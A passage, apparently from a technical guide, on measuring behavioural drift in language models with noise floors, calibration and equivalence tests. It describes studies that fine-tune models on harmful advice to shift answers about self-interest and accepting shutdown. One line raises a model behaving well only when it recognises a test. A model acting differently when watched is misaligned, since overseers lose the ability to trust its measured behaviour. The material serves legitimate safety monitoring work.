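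### The five uses side by side

| What the evaluator wants | Suitable distance | Main reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice any change | Difference in first-token log-probabilities, or TV on border inputs | Detects very small changes at little cost | Its size is no guide to importance |
| Keep the same decisions | Flip rate on the task, or TV per token if only a reported figure exists | Counts the loss directly, or nearly so | Treats harmless and costly flips alike |
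| Keep abilities | Score changes for each ability, with forward KL on the new task as a warning | Predicted forgetting best in a small network | Mixed results in language models |
| Keep safety-related tendencies | Signed change in the rate of each harmful answer, with TV over categories | Measures the feared harm and its direction | Misses tendencies that nobody tests |
| Keep an agent's pattern of actions | JS divergence from a frozen record of actions | Reacts to new actions even when the agent breaks no rule | Ignores order and targets, and varies with the tasks |

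## Calibrating the distance on the system itself

To interpret a result of 0.05 on the chosen distance, an evaluator needs to know how large the distance is when nothing has changed and how it responds to changes of known size. Both depend on the model, its settings, the questions and the number of answers, so the evaluator has to measure them on the system they will monitor.

### Why an unchanged model has a positive distance

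Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question exactly half the time, and an evaluator collects 100 answers on each of two dates. The estimated total variation (TV) is the absolute difference between the two observed shares. That difference has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100}+\frac{0.25}{100}}=0.071,$$

and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the average estimate is about 0.056. The true distance is zero, but an absolute value can't be negative, so errors in either direction raise the estimate. About one comparison in 20 gives more than 0.14.

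Adding questions doesn't remove this bias. The average TV over 1,000 such questions is still about 0.056, and it varies by only about 0.003 from one comparison to the next. Collecting more samples per question reduces the bias, but halving it takes four times as many. Using more categories increases the bias. With ten equally likely categories and 100 samples per date, an unchanged model has an average TV of 0.17.

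Subtracting the 0.056 from later results doesn't work either. The table shows what the evaluator would measure, on average, if an update raised the "yes" probability by the same amount on every question.

| True TV | Average measured TV |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.02 | 0.059 |
| 0.05 | 0.070 |
| 0.10 | 0.105 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 |

A true distance of 0.05 raises the measured value by only 0.014, while a true distance of 0.20 is measured almost exactly. An evaluator can use such a table to look up the true distance from the measured one, but small distances are hard to tell apart.

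The evaluator can avoid the bias by averaging the signed changes in the "yes" rate. The errors then cancel, so an unchanged model scores zero on average, and adding questions makes the result more precise. The disadvantage is that real changes in opposite directions also cancel.

For KL and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, there are formulas for the size of the bias. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk*, derive them for samples of $n$ and $m$ answers in $B$ categories. If nothing has changed, the estimated KL is on average

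$$\frac{B-1}{2}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right),$$

and the estimated JS is a quarter of that. In 10,000 simulated comparisons with ten categories, the average KL was 0.0091, against a prediction of 0.0090. (The prediction matches samples of 1,000, not the 500 that the paper states.)

The earlier model complies 90% of the time, hedges 8% and refuses 2%. If it didn't change, the KL measured between two dates with 500 answers each would average 0.004 and exceed 0.012 about one time in 20. The update with more refusals had a true KL of 0.0153, so 500 answers are only just enough to detect it. With 100 answers the formula would be unreliable, because it needs at least five expected answers in every category and the model would refuse only about twice. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 answers per sample. When some categories are too rare for the formula, they suggest shuffling or resampling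 the data instead.

The bias also explains why a fixed cut-off is a poor test. Banks monitor their credit models with the population stability index (PSI), which is the sum of the forward and reverse KL, and often treat a value above 0.10 as a warning. With ten equally common categories, the formula implies that an unchanged model would exceed 0.10 about 83% of the time with 100 cases per sample, but almost never with 1,000. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) criticises fixed cut-offs because they flag models for replacement too often in small samples and too rarely in large ones.

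### Variation that the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that every answer is an independent draw from the same distribution, but a real system's answers also vary with the server, the time and the order of the requests.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each at temperature 0. The number of different answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, used through OpenAI's API, and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, run locally. A model that always gave the same answer would score 3–5%, because that one answer still counts. Small changes in the wording of the prompts raised the figures to 57% and 27%. The models ran on different infrastructure, so the study can't separate the model's effect from the server's, and it counts two answers as different even if they differ only by a harmless change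 of wording. The results are still a reason not to use a noise estimate from another system.

Performance might also depend on the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent a physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 and found no long-term trend, but they did find daily and weekly rhythms that account for 20% of the variance between time points and move the average score by up to 0.14. They suggest that providers might run models more cheaply at busy times, although they did not test this.

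The evidence for these rhythms is weak. Tschisgale and Wulff report six peaks among nearly 90 frequencies, but random noise would exceed the significance threshold at 5% of frequencies, producing about four peaks by chance. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a standard deviation of 0.082 even if the model never changed. The published figures imply a value of 0.083 for the actual averages, so a rhythm could explain little of their variation. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 agents, run over five days including a weekend, responded faster at the weekend but had fairly stable average results.

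Still, a system can differ from hour to hour. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour after a change in load balancing. Spreading the baseline over a full week, as Tschisgale and Wulff recommend, takes little extra effort and guards against such effects.

The order of the requests can also affect the results. *The Randomness Floor* (2026), a study of the probabilities that models assign to tokens, found a very small but statistically significant trend over long experiments. It attributes the trend to changes in the hardware's state or numerical precision, and recommends shuffling the prompts. An evaluator who runs all the baseline questions before any questions for the new version could mistake such a trend for drift.

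### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the distance between two samples of an unchanged system. Since no formula covers every source of variation, the evaluator should measure it directly:

1. Fix everything that later monitoring will use, including the questions, settings, judge, distance and number of answers per question.
2. Sample the baseline on many occasions, spread over different days and hours. Vary the random seed and, if possible, the server, and shuffle the questions each time.
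3. Compute the distance between samples from different occasions. One sample in each pair should be as large as the stored baseline, and the other as large as a later test.
4. Take a high quantile of these distances, such as the 95th or 99th percentile, as the noise floor.

The quantile determines the number of false alarms. On an unchanged system, a weekly test would give two or three a year at the 95th percentile and about one every two years at the 99th. High quantiles are hard to estimate, however. Twenty occasions make 190 pairs, but each sample appears in 19 of them, so the pairs provide far less information than 190 independent comparisons.

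Resampling can create more comparisons, but the evaluator has to resample whole occasions, such as days, rather than single answers. Suppose a model refuses 50% of requests on average, and the rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the evaluator pools answers from many days and draws two random samples of 1,000, both samples contain about the same mix of days, so the daily variation cancels out. The 95th percentile of the absolute difference is then 4.4 points, but real comparisons between two days would exceed this 22% of the time. Collecting 10,000 answers per day makes this worse, because the threshold falls to 1.4 points and the false-alarm rate rises to 63%.

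A longer baseline captures more of the normal variation but is also more likely to contain a real change. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on the same prediction tasks for 18 months, and a change to one endpoint on November 20, 2024 shifted its results sharply within a day. Chauvin and colleagues observed 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a two-week baseline would have about a 3% chance of containing one, and a three-month baseline about 19%. The evaluator should therefore plot the baseline samples in order and check for a sudden step before combining them.

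Chauvin and colleagues also set their alarm threshold according to each endpoint's own noise. Every hour they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They recorded a suspected change only if the difference was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A noisier endpoint therefore needed a larger shift to trigger an alarm.

### Why the sample sizes have to match

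Splitting the baseline sample in half and measuring the distance between the halves is a shortcut that can fail badly, as Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) show in *Recursive Governance*, a framework for managing AI agents at banks. Their monitor converts an agent's written reasoning into embeddings. It averages 500 baseline embeddings and, separately, the 100 most recent ones from production, then measures the angle between the two averages.

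When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the alarm threshold from half-splits, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, unchanged agents exceeded it about 90% of the time. The average distance between two samples of an unchanged agent is proportional to $1/n+1/m$, where $n$ and $m$ are the sample sizes. This sum is 0.008 for two halves of 250, but 0.012, or 50% larger, for 500 baseline and 100 production samples.

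A 50% error has such a large effect because the distance combines many numbers. Each embedding in the simulation had 128 coordinates, and their random errors largely average out, so the distance between two halves varies little. Its 95th percentile would be only about 20% above its average. A typical production distance, 50% above that average, would exceed the threshold. If the evaluator were comparing a single refusal rate, the same mistake would raise the false-alarm rate only from 5% to 11%.

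Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold by imitating the real comparison. They draw 500 embeddings at random from the baseline, allowing repeats, and then independently draw 100. They compute the distance between the two averages, repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the distances as the threshold. With this threshold, the monitor flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the ten that hadn't changed.

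Mismatched sizes can also make a threshold too loose. For the lowest-risk agents, the baseline had only 50 samples, so the half-split compared two sets of 25 and was much noisier than the real comparison. It gave one drifted agent a threshold of 0.126, compared with about 0.052 from the matched method, and the monitor underestimated that agent's drift. These results all come from artificial vectors, and the simulated drift was large. The matched method resamples single answers, so it would miss any day-to-day variation. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest resampling blocks of time as future work.

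### Making known changes

The evaluator can ignore distances below the noise floor. To interpret larger distances, the evaluator can make deliberate changes of several strengths to the system and plot the distance against the strength of the change. This response curve shows where the distance first rises clearly above the noise and whether it keeps growing as the change gets stronger.

Anyone with access to a model's weights can easily make graded changes to it. Chauvin and colleagues did this to test detection methods. They fine-tuned some copies for between 1 and 512 steps, set between 0.1% and 100% of the weights to zero in others, and added random noise of varying strength to the rest. To find the weakest change that each method detected reliably, they ran 1,000 comparisons between each copy and its original, and another 1,000 between the original and itself. Tracking log-probabilities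 detected the change when only 0.1% of the weights were set to zero. Measuring accuracy on algebra questions required about 6%, and comparing 50-token answers required about 50%.

Lowering the precision of a model's weights is another convenient known change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), a judge rated answers on a seven-point scale. Storing a Qwen model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 had no measurable effect on its average rating, but storing them in 3 bits lowered it by 0.7 points. The same 3-bit method lowered a Llama model's rating by 1.8 points.

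For closed models, the evaluator can change the system prompt, the temperature or the reasoning effort. But a change that looks drastic may have little effect on the answers. In his later study of drift, Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in a model's prompt, written as if the model had produced them. The model's answers to questions about self-interest barely changed, but it ran out of tokens and failed to answer 55 of 790 test questions, compared with none after correct medical exchanges.

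Mixing answers gives exact doses without access to the weights. Suppose the evaluator replaces a random share $s$ of the baseline's answers with answers from another model or prompt. If the baseline's distribution is $p$ and the other is $r$, then

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p,\,(1-s)p+s\,r\big)=s\,\mathrm{TV}(p,r).$$

A 10% mixture has exactly twice the true total variation distance of a 5% mixture. Mixing imitates a routing fault well, but not an update that changes every answer slightly.

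Including a change that should have no effect also helps. Kaplan used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them under a rule that leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so any difference in quality would point to a software fault. During development, this test exposed two faults that would otherwise have looked like real effects. In the final experiment, the Qwen model showed no difference, but the Llama model showed a small drop of 0.14 points that Kaplan could not explain.

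#### How far a known change carries over

The measured size of a known change depends on the test conditions. Kaplan had previously tested two versions of a shortcut that skips some of a model's layers, and found losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points. In the new experiment, which used random sampling and included harder problems, the losses were 1.07 and 1.67 points. The same version had the larger loss both times.

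Distances between next-token probabilities can also mislead when compared across subjects. The 3-bit Qwen model's next-token probabilities were further from the original's on English prose than on hard maths and coding problems, yet its score fell by only 0.46 points on prose and by 1.11 on the hard problems. A different word in prose is often just as good, while a different digit in a calculation is usually wrong. Estimating loss of quality from a distance therefore requires a separate response curve for each kind of task.

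### A worked case: Kaplan's study of drift

Kaplan provides the most complete example of this kind of calibration. The October 2026 study adapts the earlier paper's method to measure changes in a model's tendencies and tests it on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

#### Questions and scoring

The study used 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needs, and 30 about oversight, such as whether it would accept being shut down. Another model wrote six paraphrases of each, giving 180 prompts per topic. A third set contained 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark.

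A separate Llama model sorted the answers into categories, one of which counted as aligned. For self-interest, only declining the extra resources counted as aligned. Drift is the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers. Kaplan compared the two models' answers to each prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancelled out.

When Kaplan had the judge score 600 answers a second time, 98.5% received the same label. On a sample of answers that took a clear position, the judge agreed with the reviewers 96% of the time. One weakness was that the judge had to assign a category even to answers that misunderstood the question. Leaving those answers out did not change the main results, but three marginal results were no longer statistically significant.

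#### The null test and the sources of noise

An arm is one version of a model, altered or unaltered, together with its settings. For the null test, each of 40 arms answered every prompt twice. On self-interest, the two samples differed by 0.6 points on average and by about 3 points in a typical case. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for two of the 40 arms, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero for one arm on oversight and for none on harmful requests.

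Kaplan then divided the variance of a comparison into three parts. The judge accounted for 2–16% and the models' randomness for 73–96%. The rest, up to 25%, came from real differences between models that varied from question to question. Improving the judge would therefore have done little to reduce the noise. The earlier study reached the same conclusion with a different judge, which accounted for 8–12% of the variance.

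Adding paraphrases has limited value too, because answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree. In some comparisons, this agreement made the variance three times what it would have been with independent answers. Kaplan therefore computed confidence intervals by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases.

The null test did not capture differences between servers. The unmodified Qwen model's results varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another, which is as large as the smallest drift the study could detect. In one case the second server's result was 2.8 points lower, but the gap shrank to 0.3 points after Kaplan removed the answers that took no position. Part of that gap may therefore have come from how the judge handled those answers.

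#### The smallest drift the test could detect

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would detect with a given probability, here 80%. A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all results would fall short. For 80% of them to pass, the true drift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so

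$$\text{minimum detectable drift}=(1.96+0.84)\times\text{standard error}=2.8\times\text{standard error}.$$

Detecting drift 90% of the time would require a factor of about 3.2. The table gives the minimum detectable drift in percentage points, taken from two comparisons for each model and setting.

| Model and setting | Aligned on self-interest | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
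| Qwen, reasoning on | about 95% | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | about 85% | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | about 63% | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

The same 30 self-interest questions could therefore detect a change of about 3 points in one system, but in another the change would have to be about 11 points. A model that nearly always gives the same kind of answer has less random variation, but if it is already at 95%, it has little room to improve, so the test could hardly detect an improvement. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. For Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, detecting a 5-point change in self-interest would take 50 to 140 questions.

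Detecting a change in rare behaviour requires far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, again with 80% probability, takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

#### Known doses of harmful training

To produce known changes, Kaplan fine-tuned models on the mixtures of correct and subtly harmful medical advice described earlier, with 6,000 questions in each. Kaplan always compared these models with a copy trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change a model even when the data are harmless. Training on correct advice alone reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points. If the comparison had been with the original model, that change would have been counted as an effect of the harmful advice.

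The table shows the drop in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

The two Qwen columns come from the same weights. At the 75% dose, the drop was 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and 30.4 points with reasoning off. A 12-point drop would indicate entirely harmful training data if reasoning was on, but a dose below 50% if it was off. In a separate run at the 75% dose, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop from 21 points to 5. A response curve measured under one setting therefore can't be used for another.

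Repeating the training with a different random seed gave similar results. At the 100% dose, the drop for Qwen with reasoning on was 12.1 points in one run and 12.4 in the other. Kaplan measured many of the reasoning-on doses on different servers from those used for the copy trained on correct advice, so differences of up to 3 points in that column may not be drift. Differences of that size are too small to explain the contrast at the 75% dose, which is about ten times as large.

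Kaplan also used a method that links patterns in the models' internal activity to traits such as power-seeking. In Qwen this measure rose steadily with the dose, but training on correct advice alone had already moved it about twice as far as adding the harmful content did. Without the copy trained on correct advice, an evaluator could have mistaken an ordinary effect of fine-tuning for a rise in power-seeking.

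#### The overall score that missed the change

Before the main study, Kaplan ran a broader test with 47 questions on seven tendencies. Training on entirely harmful advice lowered the overall share of aligned answers by only 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4. Someone who looked only at the overall score would have found no significant drift. But scores on self-interest worsened by about 18 points and scores on oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline.

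Picking out the largest changes after seeing the data tends to exaggerate them, so Kaplan wrote new questions for these two tendencies. With the new questions, the drop in self-interest was 12 points instead of 18. An evaluator who uses a pilot test to decide what to monitor should likewise calibrate on new questions.

#### Limits of the study

The study covers two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and a single author designed it with help from AI models. All the drift came from deliberate fine-tuning, not from a provider's updates. Kaplan worked out the minimum detectable drift and the sources of noise after running the experiments. The questions looked like tests, so a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could have passed. The models drifted no less on the questions that looked most like tests, but the study did not include a model that deliberately hid its behaviour.

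### What to measure again for each system

The noise floor and the minimum detectable drift have to be measured again whenever the model, setting, question set, judge, sample size or distance changes. In Kaplan's study, switching off reasoning more than doubled the minimum detectable drift on self-interest. Variation between servers has to be measured separately, because Kaplan's null test did not reveal it.

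The response curve is just as specific to the system. In Kaplan's earlier study, the same 3-bit method reduced one model's quality by more than twice as much as the other's. The order of two known changes can also differ between models. Entirely harmful medical advice lowered Qwen's self-interest score by 12 points with reasoning on, and risky financial advice lowered it by 6. For Llama, the financial advice had the larger effect, at 41 points compared with 31 for the medical advice. A team that calibrated its test on one of these models could not safely use the results to interpret drift in the other.

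The statistical rules do carry over because they follow from general mathematics. The factor of 2.8, the need to match sample sizes, and the need for four times as much data to halve the noise all hold, provided the evaluator resamples independent units such as whole questions or days. The design also carries over, including paired questions, repeated baseline samples, and a control given the same treatment without the harmful part.

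Kaplan's finding that the model's own randomness outweighs the judge's errors might also hold for other systems. It held for three small open models and two kinds of judge, but all the evidence comes from one author. It would probably fail for a vague category such as the one on which Sterna and colleagues' raters hardly agreed. An evaluator can check this cheaply by scoring a few hundred stored answers twice before deciding whether to spend the budget on more questions or a better judge.

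## Setting the drift bound and testing against it

The drift bound, which is the largest distance an evaluator will accept before someone must act, should depend on the harm that drift could do rather than on the noise floor, which varies with the test. For a model that refuses half its requests, the noise floor is about 14 percentage points with 100 answers per date and 1.4 points with 10,000. If the business can tolerate a change of 5 points, a test with 100 answers per date will miss many intolerable changes, while one with 10,000 will detect changes that don't matter.

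### From a tolerable loss to a bound

The inequalities that limit the loss from a given drift can also convert an acceptable loss into a drift bound. In the earlier example, each answer cost the company between nothing and \$5. If the company can accept an extra \$0.10 per answer, keeping total variation (TV) at or below 0.10/5 = 0.02 guarantees that the average cost stays within that limit. Similarly, if a service with a million requests a day can handle 2,000 extra refusals, its bound on TV is 0.002. For an agent that takes 50 steps, to keep the TV between whole runs within 0.10, we solve $1-(1-d)^{50}=0.10$ and get a bound of 0.0021 per step.

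These bounds are safe but often much too strict, because they allow for the worst kind of change. A response curve can give a more realistic bound. The evaluator makes a known change stronger until the loss becomes unacceptable, then uses the distance at that point as the bound. For example, if a team considers the 0.7-point quality loss in Kaplan's 3-bit Qwen model barely unacceptable, it could use that model's distance from the original. This works only for changes that resemble the known one.

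A bound also has to specify the distance and the inputs. In the running example, the midpoint of the refusal curve moves from 5 to 5.5. Suppose a safety team allows a gap of at most 0.10 between the curves. The gap reaches 0.124 at grade 5.25, so the update breaks the bound. A second team runs a homework helper whose requests are spread evenly over grades 0 to 2, and allows the average refusal rate to change by at most 0.02. The rate falls from 2.1% to 1.3%, a change of 0.008, so the same update stays within this team's bound. A team that cares about both everyday and borderline requests can set both bounds and act when an update breaks either.

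### Why "no significant change" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing has changed and measures the evidence against that assumption. A weak test will usually miss a real change. If the standard error is 3 points, for example, a real drop of 5 points will fail to reach significance about 62% of the time. A team that treats "no significant change" as a pass therefore makes passing easier by collecting less data.

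An equivalence test assumes the opposite, that the drift is at least as large as the bound, and requires evidence against that assumption. The most common version uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. With a bound of 5 points, the first test checks whether the change is above −5 and the second whether it is below +5. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5.

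| Measured change | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5 | −4.5 to +0.5 | Equivalent |
| −2 | 3 | −6.9 to +2.9 | Indeterminate |
| −2 | 0.5 | −2.8 to −1.2 | Equivalent, although the model has changed |
| −8 | 1.5 | −10.5 to −5.5 | Beyond the bound |

In the first row, the measured change of −2 points is 2.0 standard errors above −5, more than the 1.645 the test requires. In the second row, it is only 1.0 standard error above −5, so the evaluator can't claim equivalence, and can't claim a change either because the interval includes zero. In the third row, the change is real but too small to matter.

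*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, applies the same principle to success rates. An agent passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate reaches the required level. If the requirement is 90%, an agent that succeeds in 92 of 100 runs does not pass, because the 95% interval extends down to about 85%.

Drug regulation has an official bound of this kind. Dette and colleagues cite guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (2003) on whether two treatments give the body equivalent exposure to a drug. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the exposures must lie entirely within 80–125%, limits that are symmetric for a ratio because 1/0.80 = 1.25. The international guideline ICH E5, on applying trial results from one region to another, gives no number. It requires that safety and efficacy not be substantially different, but it doesn't define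 similarity precisely, and researchers have used several definitions.

### When the bound is too small for the test

An unchanged model can fail an equivalence test because the estimate varies. For it to pass 80% of the time, the bound has to be at least 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.9, standard errors. The minimum detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors, so if the bound is below that, the test is too weak to reliably detect a breach or confirm stability.

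With Kaplan's 30 questions on self-interest, the minimum detectable drift for the Llama model was 8.3 to 10.8 points, so the smallest workable bound would be about 9 to 11 points. Testing against a bound of 5 points would take roughly 90 to 150 questions, and more if the model had drifted slightly, because a harmless change of 2 points would leave only 3 points of room for error.

For rare harms, adding questions can become impractical. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, and the evaluator wants to show that an update has kept the rate within 80–125% of its old value. Even if both versions produce the same number of dangerous answers, the 90% interval fits within that range only when each has produced at least 109. That takes about 1.1 million requests per version.

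Alternatively, the evaluator can test on inputs that provoke the behaviour more often. These inputs need their own bound, because a given change in the behaviour's rate on them implies a different change on ordinary traffic. If no test within budget is strong enough, the evaluator should report that stability is unproven and limit the possible damage in other ways, such as human review or staying on the old version while the provider still offers it. Raising the bound until a test can confirm that drift is within it means accepting a larger loss, so whoever would bear that loss should make the decision deliberately.

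The evaluator should also decide in advance how to treat an indeterminate result. Collecting more answers is reasonable, but repeating an ordinary test until it passes makes a false pass more likely. A simple rule is to allow one larger follow-up test and treat a second indeterminate result as a breach.

### Sorting real results into three groups

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether training four small models for a task changed their other behaviour. They trained the models on maths or programming problems, using either supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, which rewards solutions that a program verifies. They then measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking, and applied an equivalence test with a bound of 5 percentage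 points. Each training method gave 60 results, one for each combination of model and aspect.

| Training | Equivalent | Shifted | Indeterminate | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.96 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 3 | 10 | 1.53 points |

The average for supervised fine-tuning is just inside the bound, but individual results ranged from −26.0 to +18.4 points. There were 28 changes in one direction and 30 in the other, so a signed average would have hidden most of the drift.

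For two of the models, Elcock and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning with a penalty based on the KL divergence from the original model. They split the measurements more finely for this comparison, which gave 112 results. The strongest penalty reduced the number of shifted results from 32 to 13 and raised the number of equivalent ones from 33 to 46. The other 53 were indeterminate. Counting every result that had not shifted as stable would have given 99 stable results instead of 46. The penalty also reduced beneficial changes, because it pulls the model towards the baseline whether or not the baseline was better.

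Some of the benchmarks contain only 250 questions. If a model's rate is near 50%, the difference between two independent samples of that size has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 90% interval would then extend beyond ±5 points even if the two scores were identical, so the test could not show equivalence.

Elcock and colleagues applied the same 5-point bound to all 15 aspects, although a 5-point rise in successful attacks on a model's safeguards is probably worse than a 5-point fall in how often it follows formatting instructions. They trained each combination of model, method and task only once, so their intervals leave out variation between training runs. They also don't state what distinguishes a shifted result from an indeterminate one.

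### Testing whether two curves are equivalent

A bound on the distance between two refusal curves calls for a test of the whole curves. For a distance $d$ and a bound $\varepsilon$, Dette and colleagues test

$$H_0: d\ge\varepsilon \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: d<\varepsilon.$$

Equivalence is the alternative hypothesis $H_1$, so the evaluator has to establish it by rejecting $H_0$.

For the L2 distance, they prove that the estimate $\hat d$ is approximately normal around the true value in large samples. At the 5% level, the evaluator can claim equivalence if

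$$\hat d<\varepsilon-1.645\times\text{standard error}.$$

Only one test is necessary because a distance can't be negative. Their L2 distance omits the square root and the division by the length of the range. On a scale from 0 to 10, a bound of 0.05 on the L2 gap defined earlier is therefore equivalent to a bound of $10\times0.05^2=0.025$ on their distance.

The largest gap is harder to handle because how its estimate behaves depends on where the true curves are furthest apart. The gap has a single peak when only the midpoint of a refusal curve moves, but two equal peaks, one on each side of the midpoint, when the slope doubles and the midpoint stays fixed. With two peaks, the estimate is roughly the larger of two noisy numbers, so it tends to be too high.

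Dette and colleagues deal with this by simulation, using a method called the parametric bootstrap. Möllenhoff, Bretz and Dette (2019), in *Equivalence of regression curves sharing common parameters*, set out the steps for the largest gap:

1. Fit both curves and compute the largest gap between them. If it is at or above the bound, there is no case for equivalence.
2. If it is below the bound, fit both curves again under the constraint that their largest gap equals the bound exactly. This gives the pair of curves that best fits the data among all pairs at that distance.
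3. Simulate new data from the constrained pair, fit two curves to them without the constraint, and record the largest gap. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Find the value that only 5% of the simulated gaps fall below. Claim equivalence if the observed gap is smaller than that value.

The constraint in step 2 makes this an equivalence test. The evaluator needs to know how often a system whose drift equals the bound would produce a gap as small as the observed one. Simulating from the original fits would show only how much the estimate varies around the observed gap.

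In an older method, the evaluator draws a confidence band around the difference between the curves and claims equivalence only if the whole band lies within the bound. Dette and colleagues found that this method keeps false claims of equivalence rare but often fails to detect true equivalence. Möllenhoff and colleagues gain further power when the two curves have some parameters in common. For example, an evaluator might assume that an update moved the midpoint of the refusal curve but left the slope alone. This assumption would hide any change in the slope, so Möllenhoff and colleagues provide a separate equivalence test for the parameters assumed to be shared.

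#### When the answers are yes or no

Both papers assume numerical responses, such as a patient's weight loss, with errors of constant variance. Refusals are yes-or-no answers, whose variance $p(1-p)$ changes along the curve. The same steps still make sense if the evaluator fits the curves by maximum likelihood, including in the constrained step, and simulates each answer as a refusal with the constrained curve's probability at that grade. The published proofs don't cover this version, so the evaluator should test it on simulated pairs of curves exactly at the bound and check that no more than 5% of them pass as equivalent.

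The running example shows roughly how much data this takes. If the slope stays at 1, a largest gap of 0.10 corresponds to a midpoint shift of 0.40 grades. With 100 requests per grade at each date, the estimated shift has a standard error of 0.14, so the evaluator can claim equivalence only if the estimated shift is below about 0.17 grades, which corresponds to a gap of 0.04. The table uses a normal approximation with a fixed slope to estimate how often an unchanged model would pass.

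| Requests per grade at each date | Chance that an unchanged model passes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 11% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 200 | 98% |

With 100 requests per grade, a model whose midpoint had moved by half a grade, more than the bound allows, would pass the test about 1% of the time.

### Checking continuously

These tests assume that the evaluator fixes the amount of data in advance and runs the test once. Someone who monitors a deployed model runs it repeatedly, and each run adds another chance of a false alarm. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a set level however often the evaluator runs it.

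A scoring program first gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Let $B$ be the score of a baseline answer and $B'$ the score of a later one. The distance is

$$D=\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}[\phi(B)]-\mathbb{E}[\phi(B')],$$

where $\Phi$ is a class of test functions. Each function $\phi$ turns a score into another number, and the distance is the largest difference in averages that any function in the class can produce. If $\Phi$ contained every function with values between −½ and ½, the distance would be TV. If it contained every function whose slope never exceeds 1, it would be the Wasserstein distance. Richter and colleagues use small neural networks with outputs strictly between −½ and ½, so their distance is never larger than the TV between the two distributions of scores.

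The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, the evaluator collects one answer from each version, and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

$$\frac{1+\phi(B)-\phi(B')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated distance. If the true distance is within the tolerance, this factor is on average at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which never exceeds 1, so no choice of $\phi$ can make the expected wealth grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%. The evaluator can check after every prompt and raise the alarm when it does. If every pair of answers multiplied the wealth by 1.05, the alarm would come after 62 pairs.

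The network $\phi$ learns from earlier answers which differences to bet on. It must not have access to the current pair before the bet, or the guarantee fails.

#### Experiments with toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models on unsafe answers and saved ten altered copies of each. Using up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 copies closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

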